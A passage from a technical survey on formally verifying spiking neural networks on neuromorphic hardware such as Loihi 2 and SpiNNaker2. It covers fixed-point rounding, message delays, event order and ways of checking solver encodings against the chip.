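A solver for real numbers can still give valid proofs for the chip if the formula allows for rounding. Take the example with units of 1/64 again. At each step, the chip loses less than one unit by rounding the input and less than one by rounding the halved potential. The leak also halves the loss from earlier steps. The total loss d therefore satisfies d < 4, because 4/2 + 1 + 1 = 4. The formula can then use exact potentials with a modified spike rule:

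- below θ, the neuron must stay silent;
- at θ + 4/64 or above, it must spike;
- in between, the solver may choose.

If the solver makes the same choices as the chip, both subtract the same θ and the difference stays below four units. Every run of the chip is therefore a solution of the formula, and an unsat answer applies to the chip. This is again a derivation, and it assumes that inputs are never negative. With inhibitory inputs, the solver may also need a choice just below θ, depending on how the chip rounds negative numbers.

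If the formula uses the chip's rounded weights, spikes from other neurons add no rounding error. Only the leak does. Each rounding loses less than one unit, so the total loss stays below 1/(1 − γ) units, or 100 units for γ = 0.99. *A Spiking Neural Network for Image Segmentation* (2021) estimates the average loss on the first Loihi chip at half a unit per rounding, but a proof has to cover the worst case. A threshold in Lava can be as high as about 8.4 million units, so rounding error would rarely require the solver to consider both a spike and no spike.

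Sena and colleagues check the network's source code directly. Their tool translates the code, including its fixed-point or floating-point operations, into an SMT query, so nobody has to rewrite the neuron's equations by hand, which removes one source of error. It verified networks with hundreds of neurons in less than an hour. The tests used the Iris data and an image dataset, so they do not show how well the approach handles long spike sequences.

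### Delays

In a formula with time steps, a delay of d steps only replaces the spike variable s(t) with s(t − d) in the neuron's input, so it adds no case splits. The encoding with firing times as variables is just as easy to adapt, since an input that fires at time s(i) arrives at s(i) + d.

Message delays make invariants and model checking harder, because spikes in transit are part of the state. With delays of up to 63 steps, the state has to include the last 63 outputs of each sending neuron, so a model checker that lists states may have to list up to 2^63 times as many for each such neuron. The bound for sending thresholds also needs an extra term. If a value changes by at most δ per step and its messages take d steps, the receiver's copy is off by less than θ + dδ.

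A delay error of one step can decide whether a neuron fires. Suppose two spikes each add 0.6 to a neuron with γ = 0.5 and θ = 1. If they arrive together, the potential reaches 1.2 and the neuron fires. If they arrive one step apart, it reaches only 0.3 + 0.6 = 0.9, which is below the threshold. On SpiNNaker2, a delay setting of 0 means one step and a setting of 7 means eight, so an encoding that copies the setting makes each delay one step too short.

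Pedersen and colleagues also found that neurons on Loihi 2 spike one step later than on other platforms, which they attribute to the chip checking the threshold before adding the current input. The example code in Intel's *ProcessModels* (2021), however, adds the input first, so the timing needs testing for each program. One extra step per layer only delays a feed-forward network's output, possibly past the time horizon, but in a recurrent network it changes which spikes arrive at the same time.

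### When the order of events matters

Suppose a neuron with θ = 1 and a potential of 0 receives an excitatory spike of weight 1.2 and an inhibitory spike of weight −0.5 within the same millisecond. If the neuron checks its threshold after every event, the order decides:

- excitatory spike first: the potential reaches 1.2, and the neuron fires;
- inhibitory spike first: the potential falls to −0.5, then rises to 0.7, and the neuron stays silent.

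An encoding with time steps adds both weights before checking the threshold. The sum is 0.7, so the solver proves that the neuron stays silent, but the neuron fires when the events arrive in the first order.

On Loihi 2, this problem does not arise as long as a neuron sums all of a step's input before the threshold check. SpiNNaker2 also updates its neurons only once per interval, but an overloaded processor may not finish in time. Pedersen and colleagues report that neither SpiNNaker2 nor SynSense's Speck chip is fully deterministic, and that most event-based systems don't guarantee the same individual events on every run.

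A solver does not have to try every order. Let E be the total excitation and H the total inhibition that arrive in a short window, and let the potential p start below θ. If the leak within the window is negligible, there are three cases:

- if p + E < θ, the neuron stays silent in every order;
- if p + E − H ≥ θ, it fires in every order;
- otherwise it fires in some orders and stays silent in others, so the solver may choose.

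In the example, E = 1.2 and H = 0.5, which is the third case. If p + E is below 2θ, the neuron fires at most once in the window, and with reset by subtraction, the remaining potential does not depend on the order of events. With a reset to zero, it does, because only input after the spike contributes to it. These rules are also a derivation. They are sound, but treating each neuron separately can cause false alarms if the hardware restricts which orders can occur together.

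Timed automata can represent the order of spikes directly, because a model checker explores both orders of two simultaneous signals. The automaton of De Maria and colleagues would need to be changed first, since it checks the threshold only once per period. Real-valued firing times, which Singh and colleagues use in their neurons, also distinguish which spike came first. The discrete-time SMT and MILP encodings, the Lustre circuits and the PRISM models all assume shared time steps.

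### Which techniques transfer

Most entries in the table follow from how each method works. Few of these combinations have published measurements.

| Technique | Sending threshold | Low-precision integers | Delays | No common clock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMT or MILP with time steps | one more choice per neuron and step | sound if the formula allows for rounding | yes | only with a free choice where order matters |
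| Bit-vector SMT | yes | exact | yes | only with the same free choice |
| Invariants | error below θ | add the rounding error to the bound | state must include spikes in transit | need a minimum gap between events |
| Relaxations | as noise | as noise | yes | with wider bounds |
| Firing times as variables | no, neurons send repeatedly | yes, if the potentials follow the chip's rounding | yes | with real-valued times |
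| Running every input | yes | exact | yes | no, each run shows one order |
| Timed automata | small networks | yes | with extra clocks | yes |
| PRISM models | small networks | yes | many more states | no |
| Separate sigma-delta frames | with added noise | with added noise | if all paths are equally long | no |

For Loihi 2, the main task is to reproduce the chip's integer arithmetic and timing, and bit-vectors can do both. Running every allowed input once was the fastest method for small budgets, but it doesn't verify a network on a chip that doesn't guarantee the order of events, because the same spikes could arrive in a different order on another run.

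### Checking an encoding against the chip

The most useful check is to run the solver before any verification, with the input fixed to a recorded sequence and the property left out. It should return sat with the same potentials and spikes as the deployed program at every step. An unsat answer means that the constraints contradict each other, as they can with the ε gap or with Das's printed interval bounds. A second run excludes the first solution. A deterministic network has only one solution per input, so a second sat answer means that a constraint is missing, such as the link between layers that Das's formula omits. An encoding that deliberately allows for rounding or event order will have more solutions, but the program's own run must be among them.

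Random inputs can miss errors at the threshold. In Intel's *ProcessModels*, the description of the LIF neuron says it fires when the potential exceeds the threshold, but the code also lets it fire when the two are equal. With a constant input of 5 and a threshold of 10, the code fires at step 2, while a neuron that followed the description would fire at step 3. Besides the potential, the code stores an input current, which an encoding of the simple LIF neuron would omit. By default this current never decays, so a single incoming spike keeps raising the potential at every later step.

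For Loihi 2, this comparison doesn't require the chip, because Pedersen and colleagues report that the Lava simulator matches it bit for bit. But the test has to use Lava's fixed-point model. In Intel's example network of 400 neurons, the spike times of the floating-point and fixed-point versions diverged after the first few steps. Intel expected this because the network is chaotic, and overall activity remained similar. The formula should also take its weights from the file the chip loads. *Efficient Deployment of Spiking Neural Networks on SpiNNaker2 for DVS Gesture Recognition* (2025) makes this possible for SpiNNaker2 by adding rounded parameters to the NIR format.

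Every counterexample should be tested on the chip. If the violation doesn't occur, the encoding is wrong or allows behaviour that the chip can't produce. On a chip with unpredictable event order, one run is not enough to establish this. SpiNNaker2's software can record when each processor finishes its work in each interval, which shows whether a run broke the assumption that all processors advance in common time steps.

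An unsat answer also needs a check that the property does not hold vacuously. One check is to ask the solver for an allowed input that differs from the original. Another is to replace the property with one known to be false. For example, if the network outputs 7 on the original input, the solver must return sat when given the claim that the output always stays below 7. If it returns unsat, the constraints exclude a run that the network can produce.

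Finally, the solver should supply a proof that another program can check. For bit-vectors, the solver can translate the query into a propositional formula, and SAT solvers such as CaDiCaL, which Henzinger and colleagues used, can produce a proof that a much smaller program can check. The translation still needs to be checked separately. For real arithmetic, a list of the cases with the multipliers for each serves the same purpose. The bounds for sending thresholds and leaks don't need a solver. A proof assistant such as Rocq, which Bahrami and colleagues used for small spiking circuits, could check them once for all values of θ and γ.
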